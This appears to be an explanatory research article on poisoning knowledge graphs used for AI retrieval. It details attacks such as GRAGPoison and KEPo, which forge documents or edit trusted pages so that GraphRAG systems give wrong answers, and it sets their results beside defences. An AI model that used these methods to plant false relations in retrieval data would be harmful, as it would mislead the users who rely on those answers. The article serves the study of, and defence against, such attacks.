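# Knowledge-graph security: forged source documents, altered edges and costly queries in graph databases used for AI retrieval

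## How documents become a graph that an AI system reads

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities (people, companies, drugs, places) and the named relations that join them. Computer scientists call the entities nodes and the relations edges. Two large examples are Wikidata, which the public can edit, and SNOMED CT, a reference work of clinical terms. Developers now connect such graphs to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so that a model can look up facts to answer a question. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from material that software fetches when the question is asked.

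An answer of this sort can be no better than the graph behind it. Someone who gets a false fact into the graph can mislead everybody who asks about it, and someone who ties up the database can leave them with no answer at all. Where such a person could get in depends on how a fact travels from a page to an answer. Two short invented passages are enough to follow the route:

> Halden Motors buys the battery cells for its vans from Corvane Cells.

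> Corvane Cells has belonged to the investment firm Orrin Holdings since 2021.

Suppose the two passages are on different websites, and a user asks who owns the firm that makes Halden's battery cells. Neither passage alone contains the answer. This is a multi-hop question, which requires following two or more relations in sequence, in this case from Halden to its supplier and then from the supplier to its owner. Ordinary RAG can struggle with such questions. The software converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The second passage mentions neither Halden nor vans, so it may rank too low to reach the model.

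### From web page to graph

GraphRAG is RAG in which a language model first turns the documents into a knowledge graph. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) described the best-known version in *From Local to Global*. Microsoft, where they worked, publishes it as open-source software under the same name, called Microsoft GraphRAG here to distinguish it from the method. A review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, lists it with HippoRAG, LightRAG and several other later systems. These systems differ in detail, but all need some form of ingestion, the steps from fetching a document to storing its statements in the graph.

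A company may load its own files, but *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the builders of these databases often rely on web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically. A crawler that visits the two websites copies both passages, along with anything else people have put on those pages.

The software then cuts each document into chunks short enough for a language model to process one at a time. The simplest method gives every chunk a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), with some overlap between chunks, but it can cut a thought in half. Longer chunks cost less because they require fewer calls to the model, but Edge and colleagues warn that the model then misses more of the information early in the chunk. In the example, each passage is one chunk. Microsoft GraphRAG keeps the chunks after building the graph, and Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow* describes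 them as source references, which let a user trace a stored item back to its text.

The next step is extraction, in which the software prompts a language model to list the entities in each chunk and the relations between them. Each entity has a name, a type and a short description, and each relation has a source, a target and a description. From the first chunk, the model should extract two companies, Halden Motors and Corvane Cells, and a relation showing that Corvane supplies Halden. From the second, it should extract Corvane Cells again, Orrin Holdings, and an ownership relation.

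Edge and colleagues describe extraction as a form of summarising, since the model may record a relation that the text only implies. Their example is a news item about NeoChip, a chipmaker whose shares have just begun trading and which a firm called Quantum Systems acquired in 2016. The extracted relation is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until it "became publicly traded". That inference is reasonable and may be right, but the news item doesn't mention the ownership ending, and a parent company can keep most of the shares after a flotation. The graph therefore contains the model's interpretation of the document, and a writer who can predict that interpretation has some control over the graph.

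The software now has a small graph for each chunk and must join them. Edge and colleagues matched entities by exact name, while Microsoft's documentation requires the same name and type. Corvane Cells appears in both chunks, so the two mentions become one node, and a language model combines their descriptions into a shorter one. That node links Halden to Orrin, which makes the multi-hop question answerable. If the second website had written "Corvane Cells Ltd", exact matching would have left two nodes with no path between them. Edge and colleagues consider their method fairly resilient to such duplicates because later steps usually group them together. This grouping helps more with broad summaries than with a question that depends on one particular link. When several chunks state the same relation, the number of repeats becomes the weight of the edge. Matching by name and type ignores who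 wrote the page, so a forged page that uses the exact name "Corvane Cells" attaches its statements to the genuine node.

The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many links to each other, and keeps dividing those until no further split is possible. Three companies alone would all fall into one community, but in a graph of the whole motor industry they might belong to a cluster of battery firms inside a larger cluster of parts makers. A language model writes a summary of each community from the descriptions of its nodes and edges. If these descriptions are too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the software adds them in order of prominence, starting with edges whose two ends have the most connections. For a large community, it can use the summaries of the smaller communities inside it instead.

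Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, write the procedure compactly. For chunks $c_1, \dots, c_m$,

$$G_i = f_{\text{extract}}(c_i), \qquad G = \bigcup_{i=1}^{m} G_i, \qquad \{C_1, \dots, C_k\} = f_{\text{community}}(G),$$

where $G_i$ is the small graph from one chunk, $G$ the merged graph and $C_1$ to $C_k$ the communities, each of which then gets its summary. Each function works on the output of the one before. A false statement that survives extraction therefore passes into the merged graph and can pass into the summaries too, and nothing in the sequence sends the software back to ask whether the page deserved belief.

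### From question to answer

Microsoft GraphRAG offers two main ways to use the result. Local search suits questions about particular things. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Local Search*, it first finds the entities closest in meaning to the question and uses them as access points. From there it collects connected entities, relations, community summaries and the original chunks, ranks them, and keeps what fits into the context window. For the question about Halden's battery cells, the likely access points are Halden Motors and Corvane Cells, and the edge to Orrin Holdings is one step away.

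*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that retrieval favours relations attached to entities with many connections, so an attacker's planted fact about a name that occurs nowhere else tends to rank below established ones. The paper's attack, GRAGPoison, adds supporting relations to overcome this.

Global search is for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main risks in the supply of van parts?", where no single entity is a sensible place to start. The software takes the community summaries from one level of the hierarchy, shuffles them and divides them into batches. A language model drafts a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers that score zero and fills a new context window with the rest, starting with the highest-scoring, and the model writes the final answer from these. Lower levels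 give more thorough answers but require more computation, as Microsoft's *Global Search* explains. In a later Microsoft blog post, *GraphRAG*, the developers called the fixed-level method expensive and inefficient because it includes many irrelevant reports, and presented a version that selects communities dynamically. The main point for security is that the final answer rests on summaries of extracted descriptions, two or more rewritings away from any web page.

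### Ready-made graphs, triples and database queries

Some systems use an existing knowledge graph instead of building their own. RAG over such a graph is called KG-RAG, and the graph might be Wikidata or Freebase, a large general-purpose graph that researchers still use for tests. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, divide KG-RAG into two stages: a retriever picks out the part of the graph relevant to the question, and a language model answers from that part, usually after the software has written it out as text. They note that many papers also call this GraphRAG. The distinction matters for attacks because someone with editing rights over a KG-RAG system's graph can enter a relation directly, while an attacker who forges a page to target GraphRAG depends on the extracting model to pick up the intended relation.

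Graphs of this type usually hold triples. A triple is one fact in the form head entity, relation, tail entity, and the two passages come down to two of them:

- (Corvane Cells, supplies, Halden Motors)
- (Orrin Holdings, owns, Corvane Cells)

The second triple has no obvious place for the year 2021. A property graph does, because its nodes and edges carry named values: the edge "owns" can have a property "since" with the value 2021. Graf (2026), in *Graphify*, formally defines a property graph as one in which every edge runs from one node to another, and every node and edge has a label and may have any number of properties. GraphRAG systems add something similar to plain triples by attaching written descriptions to entities and relations. Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG both build graphs of this kind, which *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 study of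 data leaks, describes as the most widely used in practice. An attacker can hide a false claim in a description as well as in an edge.

Property graphs live in databases that have query languages of their own, and some AI systems use these instead of ranking entities or summaries. A language model translates the user's question into a query, the database runs it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. Two languages dominate the cases in the literature. Cypher began as the language of the database Neo4j, and the openCypher project has worked on standardising it since 2015. It is declarative: the user describes a pattern and the database finds the matches. In openCypher, the question about Halden's supplier looks like this:

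```
MATCH (:Company {name: 'Halden Motors'})
      <-[:SUPPLIES]-(:Company)
      <-[:OWNS]-(owner:Company)
RETURN owner.name
```

Round brackets stand for nodes, square brackets for edges, and the arrowheads show which way each edge runs. Gremlin, the graph traversal language of the Apache TinkerPop project, has the user write the steps of a walk through the graph:

```
g.V().has('Company', 'name', 'Halden Motors')
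     .in('SUPPLIES')
     .in('OWNS')
     .values('name')
```

The walk starts at Halden Motors, follows the "supplies" edge backwards to Corvane Cells, then follows the "owns" edge backwards to the owner and returns its name. Both queries return Orrin Holdings and change nothing in the database. Graf reports that more graph databases support Gremlin, but that Cypher is more popular with users. Amazon Neptune, a commercial cloud service, accepts both.

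### Three points of attack

The documents are the easiest part of the system for an attacker to reach. An attacker needs only to publish something that a crawler will collect, or to edit a page that the system's owner already trusts. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can add text to public sources, put questions to the system and read its replies, with no other access. Liang and colleagues assume even less access. Their attacker cannot see the genuine documents or the graph, and has to guess the graph's relations from the questions under attack. Wen and colleagues study small changes to existing text, such as a few words in a Wikipedia article. In all three cases the usual harm is a wrong answer, for example that a firm called Brask Capital owns Corvane Cells.

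An attacker needs write permission to alter the stored graph itself. On Wikidata, opening an account can be enough. Inside a company, the attacker needs a password, a badly configured server, or an AI agent with write access that can be prompted to make the change. Zhao and colleagues limit their attacker to adding triples, because many public graphs require further permissions for changes and deletions. Here too the main harm is a wrong answer, which an attacker can cause without a forged document by adding one edge from Brask Capital to Corvane Cells. Deleting the genuine edge can leave the system unable to answer the ownership question, though the service keeps running for everyone else.

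At the query interface, an attacker who can send queries to the database, either directly or through an AI system that writes them on request, needs only read permission to make the service unavailable. A query of a few lines can require so much work that other users' requests time out, even though the graph stays correct. If the connection also permits writing, a query can change the graph, which again creates a risk of wrong answers.

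### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually report the effect of poisoning as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attack gets the result that they count as success. That result varies from paper to paper. Liang and colleagues define two versions. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \neq y],$$

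where $X$ is the set of targeted questions with their correct answers, $y$ is the correct answer to question $x$, $\hat{y}$ is the system's answer, and the bracket counts 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. In a targeted attack, the answer must match the one that the attacker chose in advance. If the attacker wants "Brask Capital" and the system names some third firm, the attack has succeeded by the first definition and failed by the second.

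The thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes an experiment that planted five false passages for each of 150 questions about British building rules, in two batches. The correct value was missing from 60 and 62 per cent of the answers, but the attacker's value replaced it in only 22 and 27 per cent. The attack's success rate was therefore about six in ten if success means that the correct value is missing, or about one in four if the attacker's value must also appear in its place.

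He also counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can lower the ASR simply by making the system decline to answer. Every defence in the thesis that checked answers against their cited evidence met its target by refusing 69 to 80 per cent of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on an unpoisoned graph fell by up to 74 percentage points. A low ASR for a defended system therefore means little without knowing how often the system still answers.

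The untargeted count can credit the attacker with mistakes the system would have made anyway. RoG, one of the KG-RAG systems that Zhao and colleagues tested, put a wrong answer first on about a fifth of the questions in one standard test before any attack on the graph. Partly for this reason, the researchers chose specific false answers to look for on each question. They also measured the attacker's share of the system's answers, because a question can have several answers and ASR alone does not show whether the false one appeared by itself or with four correct ones.

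Wen and colleagues wrote 20 to 30 questions for each document and had a language model judge whether the answers were poisoned. With so few questions, one different verdict changes the rate for that document by three to five percentage points.

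## Spoofed documents that plant false relations: GRAGPoison and KEPo

A forged document that misleads plain RAG is often less effective once software has turned it into a graph. The usual baseline for comparison is PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues presented in 2025. The attacker writes about five short passages for each targeted question. Each passage opens with text that will get it retrieved. This can be the question itself, because no text has an embedding closer to the question's. The rest states the wrong answer. This usually works against plain RAG because the language model receives the passage word for word.

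Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue, a standard set of multi-hop questions, and measured an ASR of 88.4 per cent on plain RAG and 57.6 per cent on GraphRAG. Chen and colleagues later repeated the comparison with different software and a stricter definition of success, and found almost the same drop, from 84.2 to 53.6 per cent. On questions about cancer guidelines, the ASR fell further, from 72.2 to 15.2 per cent.

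Part of the loss happens at extraction, because a question doesn't contain a whole relation. "Who owns Corvane Cells?" names one company but not the one that owns it. The half of the passage that asserts the answer may also contain too little detail to produce a firm link, so the false claim can be lost before it reaches the graph. Chen and colleagues similarly explain that hidden instructions, another common trick, fail because a command to ignore earlier text contains no entities to extract.

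The rest of the loss happens at retrieval, which favours well-connected entities. A false claim that survives extraction tends to sit in a small cluster with few links to the rest of the graph, so it may never reach the model. A forged document therefore has to state a complete relation between named things and link it to a part of the graph that already ranks well.

### One false relation for many questions

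GRAGPoison, the attack that Liang and colleagues designed for graphs, relies on the fact that questions about one subject tend to need the same relations. Suppose an attacker wants wrong answers to four questions about the companies in the earlier example:

1. Who owns the firm that makes Halden's battery cells?
2. In which city does the owner of Corvane Cells have its head office?
3. Who is the chief executive of the firm that owns Corvane Cells?
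4. In which country does Halden's cell supplier have its factory?

From the wording, the attacker can work out which relations each answer needs.

| Relation | Questions that need it |
|---|---|
| Who owns Corvane Cells | 1, 2, 3 |
| Who supplies Halden's cells | 1, 4 |
| Where Corvane's owner has its head office | 2 |
| Who runs Corvane's owner | 3 |
| Where Halden's supplier has its factory | 4 |

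One false relation on the way to an answer can spoil the answer, so the attacker wants the shortest list of relations that touches all four questions. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem. GRAGPoison uses the greedy method, which doesn't always find the shortest list but is quick. Let $U$ be the set of questions that the attacker has not yet dealt with, and $Q(r)$ the set of questions that need relation $r$. Each round picks

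$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \, |Q(r) \cap U|$$

and then removes the questions in $Q(r^*)$ from $U$.

In the first round, the attacker chooses the ownership of Corvane because it covers three questions, more than any other relation. This leaves only question 4. The supply relation appears in questions 1 and 4, but question 1 is already covered, so it now counts for one question, the same as the relation about the factory. The attacker can use either one to cover question 4. Two false relations are enough for all four questions, whereas PoisonedRAG would use about twenty passages.

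For each relation on the list, the attacker invents a false one that keeps one entity and replaces the other with an entity of the same type. If Orrin Holdings owns Corvane Cells, the false relation might be that Brask Capital owns it. The forged passage uses Corvane's exact name, so the graph shows two owners for the same node. The passage also includes a short cover story to give the model a reason to choose the false owner.

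Brask Capital would still rank poorly if it appeared in only one edge, so the attacker adds passages that link it to other people and companies and repeat its connection to Corvane. These supporting relations give the false owner more neighbours in the graph, so the ranking that made PoisonedRAG less effective now helps the attacker.

The false owner upsets questions 2 and 3 as well, since the system may now look for the head office and chief executive of Brask instead of Orrin. An attacker who wanted a particular city in the answer would have to plant that too. The main results in the paper are untargeted, so any wrong city counts as a success. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Liang and colleagues measured:

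| Questions | ASR (%) | Tokens of forged text per question |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 89.2 | 122.3 |
| Geographic | 76.1 | 104.7 |
| Medical | 75.8 | 133.0 |
| Cyber-security | 96.4 | 116.5 |

On MuSiQue, the attack thus regained all the effectiveness that PoisonedRAG had lost in moving from plain RAG to a graph. It also used about 18 per cent less text, at 122 tokens per question against 148 for PoisonedRAG. The reduction is smaller than in the invented example because the supporting passages take up space and real questions overlap less neatly. Questions with no relation in common would give no such reduction.

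*Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) presents an attack on Microsoft GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2, and measures leverage directly as the number of questions affected by each modification. The attack scored between 3.41 and 6.00, compared with 0.32 to 1.36 for PoisonedRAG. In one test on HippoRAG 2, it changed only 49 of 311,419 stored structures and reached an ASR of 94.44 per cent. Microsoft GraphRAG stores far fewer structures, so the 300 to 450 changes needed there amounted to nearly 5 per cent of them. The attack may therefore be harder for the owner of a large graph to notice, because it changes a smaller share of the structures.

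Liang and colleagues also removed parts of GRAGPoison to see how much each contributed. Within the cover story, the claim that the rival relation is more recent had the most influence. This makes sense when a model is given two owners and has no other way to choose between them. If a passage explains that the ownership has changed, the model can treat the two statements as true of different dates rather than contradictory. KEPo builds its entire forgery around this kind of change over time.

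### A forged history

KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) presents a true claim first and leads the language model from it to the false one. A false claim stated outright conflicts with the rest of the graph, and a model whose training data covered the subject may correct it.

To attack the question about Corvane's owner, the attacker would first ask the system and get the true answer, that Orrin Holdings has owned the firm since 2021. If the reply contained no date, the attacker's own language model would infer a plausible one. That model would then write a false fact with a later date, in practice the day of the attack, and a passage linking the true fact to the false one, which might describe a sale to Brask Capital. The model would also invent an earlier stage and a passage leading from it to the true fact. The finished document would be a short history in five parts, of which only the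 middle part is true.

Chen and colleagues add background and a source to make the history more credible. In their example about diagnosing rectal cancer, the forged text describes MRI scans and colonoscopy, which the genuine guidelines recommend, as older practice that newer methods are replacing. It attributes the change to an international report. A reader who knew the genuine guidelines would see them acknowledged and could easily mistake the rest for a real update.

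The true fact in the middle also causes extraction to tie the false statement to a community that the question will retrieve anyway, because the fact contains the exact names of genuine entities. The attacker doesn't need to outrank the genuine material, since the forged statement is retrieved with it.

The argument for why this works is based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Chen and colleagues use a conditional form, which measures how surprising a text $Y$ is after a text $X$:

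$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $p(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $Y$ after reading $X$, and $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in $Y$. Let $f$ be the true fact, $f^*$ the false one, and $L$ the linking passage. For simplicity, let $f^*$ and $L$ each be $n$ tokens long. The false fact on its own has a perplexity of

$$p(f^* \mid f)^{-1/n}.$$

With the link in front of it, the perplexity of the two together is

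$$\big[\, p(L \mid f) \; p(f^* \mid L, f) \,\big]^{-1/2n}.$$

The derivation assumes that the false fact follows almost inevitably given the link, so that $p(f^* \mid L, f)$ is close to 1. It also assumes that the link is more predictable than the bare false claim, because the link starts from something true. If both assumptions hold, the second expression must be smaller than the first.

As an invented example, suppose the link and the false claim are each 20 tokens long, and the claim alone has a probability of $10^{-40}$. Its perplexity is then $10^{40/20}$, or 100. If the link has a probability of $10^{-30}$ and makes the claim nearly certain, the perplexity of the pair is $10^{30/40}$, or about 5.6.

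Part of that drop comes from averaging. If the link were as improbable as the bare claim, the perplexity would still fall from 100 to 10, because the same improbability would be spread over twice as many tokens. The GraphRAG software described earlier also does not calculate perplexity when it builds the graph or ranks the results. The formula is best treated as a rough measure of how well the forged text fits its surroundings. Removing parts of the forged history gives better evidence of its effect.

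Chen and colleagues did this on LightRAG, with questions about little-known works of fiction from before the twentieth century. In local search, the complete attack had an ASR of 63.3 per cent. This fell to 46.5 per cent without the link to the false fact, 45.4 per cent without the earlier link, and 36.6 per cent without either, almost exactly what PoisonedRAG achieved on the same questions. The links therefore seem to account for KEPo's whole advantage over the older attack in this test. However, removing them also shortens the text, which may explain some of the difference. In a separate test on GraphRAG, documents of fewer than 60 words did poorly, and extra length helped less after about 100 words.

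The attack needs few resources. Documents written by Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, reached 60.5 per cent in the same test, against 63.3 per cent for those written by GPT-4o. The choice of model to answer the questions made even less difference, with results on the fiction questions ranging from 62.9 to 64.0 per cent across four models from different developers.

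### Why the two papers disagree about GRAGPoison

KEPo's average ASR across three sets of questions was 72.2 per cent in GraphRAG's local search and 31.7 per cent in its global search. GRAGPoison, in the same experiment, managed only 53.8 and 10.7 per cent, far below the figures in its own paper. The averages that Chen and colleagues measured, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Plain RAG | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global | HippoRAG 2 |
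|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8 | 40.1 | 10.7 | 33.1 | 27.2 | 45.6 |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9 | 54.1 | 18.7 | 57.8 | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5 | 53.8 | 10.7 | 49.1 | 36.9 | 46.9 |
| KEPo | 79.8 | 72.2 | 31.7 | 65.3 | 50.3 | 61.7 |

CorruptRAG is a refinement of PoisonedRAG for plain RAG. All four attacks succeed about 80 per cent of the time against plain RAG, so the graph accounts for the differences between them. Oddly, GRAGPoison, which was designed for graphs, does no better on them than CorruptRAG.

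The choice of questions explains much of the difference. On MuSiQue, the question set that both papers use, GRAGPoison reached 80.2 per cent in local search, fairly close to the 89.2 per cent in its own paper. KEPo reached 83.2 per cent on the same questions, only three points higher. GRAGPoison's average fell because it reached only 52.4 per cent on the fiction questions and 28.7 per cent on the cancer questions. Many of these need a longer answer that draws on several facts. The question about rectal cancer, for instance, covers the main methods of both diagnosis and follow-up, so an attack that swaps one relation for another has no single relation to target.

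The two papers also define success differently. Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. Chen and colleagues counted a reply only if GPT-4o judged that it supported the attacker's chosen answer and that no other part of it conflicted with that answer. A reply that named Brask Capital and then mentioned that other sources name Orrin would have failed this test.

The set-ups also differed, including the models. GRAGPoison's code was not public, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its description. They gave it one forged text per question, which probably removes some of the benefit of sharing relations and supporting passages among questions. They also ran the tests on Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified open-source version whose global search takes the top-ranked communities, whereas Microsoft's drafts partial answers from all of them. They consider the two search methods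 comparable on small collections but warn that performance may suffer in large ones. The 53.8 per cent is a result for a rebuilt attack under harder conditions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 89.2 per cent, although these differences don't make either figure wrong.

KEPo's average success rate of 31.7 per cent in global search combines rates of over 40 per cent on the fiction and cancer questions with only 10.3 per cent on MuSiQue, where KEPo was slightly behind CorruptRAG. KEPo's averages also include some successes on questions that the system got wrong before the attack. On questions that the system had answered correctly, KEPo averaged 63.1 per cent in local search and 27.1 per cent in global search.

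Global search is harder to poison because a forged text of 100 words has little effect on the summary of a large community. Chen and colleagues tried to overcome this by linking several forged documents into one larger false community, but the average rose by only 1.4 points in global search and 0.9 in local. The benefit levelled off after five linked documents and reversed slightly at eight, as the added documents became less related to each other.

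An attack can still fail after the forged material is retrieved. On LightRAG with the cancer questions, global search ranked forged material among its top ten results for 78.2 per cent of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 42.5 per cent. The model must therefore have received the false claim in many cases without giving the attacker's answer.

### A comparison with equal budgets

The comparison in the KEPo paper was unequal because PoisonedRAG had five forged texts per question and the other attacks had one. The thesis by He on British building rules compared text and graph poisoning with the same budget of five passages per question. It also fixed the hypotheses and the scoring in writing before the first attack. The attacks targeted LightRAG with an index of 850 chunks from two official volumes, and they succeeded if the attacker's value replaced the correct one. The model answered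 each of the 150 questions three times, and the majority decided the result.

The thesis predicted that the graph attack would do better than the PoisonedRAG-style text attack, but the graph attack succeeded on 22 questions and the text attack on 33. Twenty questions were vulnerable only to the text attack and nine only to the graph attack. The difference could be due to chance after correction for the number of hypotheses in the study, so it isn't strong evidence that text poisoning works better. It does count against the idea that the graph is always the easier target.

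A likely reason is that LightRAG, in the mode the thesis used, gives the model retrieved chunks of text as well as graph data. PoisonedRAG's passages can therefore reach the model as text, even if they are not extracted into the graph. The text attack also worked in a supplementary test with the graph switched off, where accuracy on the targeted questions that were answered fell from 92 to 71 per cent.

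The test also put GRAGPoison at a disadvantage, because He replaced its claim of recency with a dispute about where a rule applies. This made the comparison between text and graph cleaner, but it removed the part of the cover story that Liang and colleagues had found most influential. For seven questions, the procedure produced no forged passage, and these counted as failures. Every question also got its own five passages, so an attack that can serve several questions at once gained nothing from doing so. Among the 60 questions whose attacked entity was also relevant to another target, the text attack succeeded 11 times and the graph attack 9. Among the other 83 questions that both could attack, the text attack succeeded 20 times and the graph attack 13. The narrower gap in the first group would be expected if GRAGPoison benefits from overlap, but the numbers are too small to establish that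 it does.

More passages did make the text attack stronger. Raising the number from one to five per question increased its ASR from 16 to 22 per cent on one half of the questions and from 11 to 27 per cent on the other. The extra passages changed the balance of the evidence, with forged text growing from about 22 to 42 per cent of the references in an answer. Retrieval can't explain the higher ASR, since every poisoned answer cited the forged passage even when there was only one.

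He also tried a forgery similar to KEPo's, using only three invented notices that a 2026 amendment had changed a rule. All 18 answers repeated the false value and explained that it had replaced the old one. None counted as a successful attack under the thesis's strict definition, because the answers still mentioned the true value as the earlier rule, and the automatic scoring marked ten of them correct. An engineer who followed one of those answers would have used the wrong measurement, so an ASR that counts only answers missing the true value can overlook the harm that a forged history is meant to cause.

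The model's confidence ratings were little help in detecting the attack. When asked to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, the model gave the top mark to 95 per cent of answers from the clean index and 75 per cent of answers from an index poisoned to attack half the questions. Of the answers with top marks, 91 per cent were correct on the clean index and 62 per cent on the poisoned one.

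### Defences that look for suspicious text

Many defences against PoisonedRAG rely on forged passages looking unusual or depending on the exact wording of a question. GRAGPoison's passages are fluent and don't contain the question. Liang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the question, checking for consistency and filtering by perplexity all failed to stop the attack, although labelling texts by the credibility of their source did better. Consistency is a weak test here because a system using a poisoned graph can give the same wrong answer every time.

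Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, measured some of these failures. They ran a GRAGPoison-style attack on Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG and kept 300 questions from each of two sets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, on which the attack had succeeded. Without a defence, the ASR on these questions was therefore 100 per cent by design. Paraphrasing the question lowered the ASR to between 90 and 94 per cent in three of the four combinations of system and question set, and made no difference in the fourth. Letting the model draw on its own knowledge as well as the graph helped even less, with 96 to 100 per cent of attacks still succeeding.

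Given a random forged passage and a random clean one, the perplexity filter rated the forged one as stranger 54 per cent of the time on MuSiQue and 64 per cent on HotpotQA. Guessing would be right half the time. *Hop-Decayed Influence* similarly reports that its own attack evaded perplexity filters and paraphrasing more than 99 per cent of the time.

KEPo was just as hard to filter. In global search on the fiction questions, its attack success rate was 41.6 per cent without a defence. Chen and colleagues tried paraphrasing, an instruction to disregard commands in the retrieved text, and a scan for suspicious phrases, but the rate stayed between 41.0 and 41.5 per cent. The forged histories contain no commands to disregard, and a scanner can't easily distinguish them from ordinary encyclopaedic prose.

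A filter that did not analyse the writing did much better. He gave LightRAG a list of approved documents with a digital fingerprint of each, and moved chunks from any other document down the ranking. On the index with the graph attack, this cut the ASR from 15.7 to 2.3 per cent and raised the share of correct answers to poisoned questions from 42 to 86 per cent, with no refusals. Another defence in the thesis deleted edges that contradicted a table of known measurements, but it had no measurable effect. The forged passages disputed which rule applied rather than the numbers in it, so the edges seldom contradicted the table.

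Even with the approved list, a few attacks succeeded although no forged chunk had reached the model. When He recorded everything the model received for two of the affected questions, the false claim was in the descriptions of entities and relations. LightRAG writes those descriptions at ingestion by merging material from several documents, and it keeps no record of which document each part came from, so the filter could block a forged page but not what LightRAG had already extracted from it.

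The same gap let through a genuine amendment that wasn't on the approved list. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment wasn't in the index. An approved list therefore needs to be applied before ingestion, which would keep out both forged documents and genuine ones that aren't listed.

### Checking each step of the answer

HoG-GRAG, the defence that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues propose, runs between retrieval and the final answer and looks for damage in the chain of relations behind that answer. It splits a multi-hop question into steps, so the question about Halden becomes "Which firm makes Halden's battery cells?" followed by "Who owns that firm?" For each step, a small language model lists every answer it finds in the retrieved part of the graph. If a step has no answer or more than one, the software flags the question as possibly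 poisoned.

Suppose a forged document names a fictitious supplier, Tessel Cells, and the model follows it. The graph may not record who owns Tessel, in which case the second step returns no answer. If the forgery instead concerns Corvane's owner, the second step may return two competing answers, Orrin and Brask. In the experiments, 71 to 84 per cent of the flags came from a step that returned no answer, and the rest came from competing answers.

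The software then tries to repair the chain. It uses the first answer at each step and saves any others. When a step finds no answer, the software searches the full graph, and if that also fails, it goes back and tries a saved answer. The model that writes the final answer receives only the relations that support the completed chain. This can work even though the full graph is poisoned, because GRAGPoison adds false edges without removing true ones. If an attacker could delete the true edge, the repair could not recover it.

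The results below are percentages. The paper gives its repair rate as a share of the flagged questions. Multiplying this rate by the detection rate gives the share of all 300 poisoned questions that the system then answered correctly.

| System and questions | Poisoned questions flagged | Repaired, of those flagged | Repaired, of all 300 | Clean questions flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
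| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 7.7 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 6.3 |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3 | 69.8 | 54.0 | 9.3 |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7 | 61.3 | 43.3 | 8.0 |

On questions where every attack had succeeded, the procedure recovered about half the answers, while paraphrasing recovered at most a tenth. After the full procedure, the system still answered 98 to 99 per cent of the clean questions correctly, including most of those it had flagged by mistake. Each question needed between three and four extra calls to the small model.

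The method works less well when the false relation is in the last step, as it would be for Corvane's owner. No later step can rule out a candidate, so the software picks the one whose supporting relations overlap most with the rest of the chain, or picks arbitrarily if there is a tie. In one case, the question was when a cricket ground opened. The graph contained both 1857 and 1860, and the software picked the wrong year.

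It can also miss a forgery that leads to a plausible answer. One question was about the stadium where a football coach had won a particular bowl game. A false relation replaced the game with a more famous one, and the graph contained a stadium for that game too. Every step had exactly one answer, so the software flagged nothing. An attacker who knew about the defence could plant a complete chain of false relations to get the same result.

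Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested the defence only on two-step questions that were already split into steps, instead of having the software split them. Mistakes in splitting a question could cause false alarms or hide a poisoned step, but the team did not measure how often this would happen. They also did not test the defence against KEPo, whose forged histories include the true fact and present the false one as its successor.

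## Small edits to trusted documents: TKPA, UKPA and LogicPoison

GRAGPoison and KEPo add documents, so the true statement stays in the graph beside the false one, and a defence can sometimes recover it. An attacker who edits a page the system already uses can remove the true statement. For example, if a wiki article names Orrin Holdings as the owner of Corvane Cells, and an attacker changes the name to Brask Capital before ingestion, the graph will show only the wrong owner. The edit adds no new source, so a list of approved websites would not block it unless the list also included a fingerprint of each page's text.

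Wen and colleagues designed two attacks of this kind. The Targeted Knowledge Poisoning Attack (TKPA) changes the answers to chosen questions. The Universal Knowledge Poisoning Attack (UKPA) aims to lower accuracy on any question about a document. They tested both on Microsoft GraphRAG, using graphs that were each built from a single text, either a long Wikipedia article or *The Little Prince*.

### How TKPA chooses what to rewrite

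TKPA starts with a question and picks one entity in it as the target. Because communities sit inside larger communities, the target belongs to several of them. TKPA gives each one a vulnerability score:

$$V_{\text{score}} = \frac{(1 + D_e)(1 + C_e)}{\log(1 + \text{TLen})}$$

$D_e$ is the target's degree centrality, or how many other members of the community it links to directly. $C_e$ is its betweenness centrality, or how often the shortest path between two other members runs through it. TLen is the length of the community's summary. The score is high when the target is central to the community and the summary is short, since a short summary takes less editing to change.

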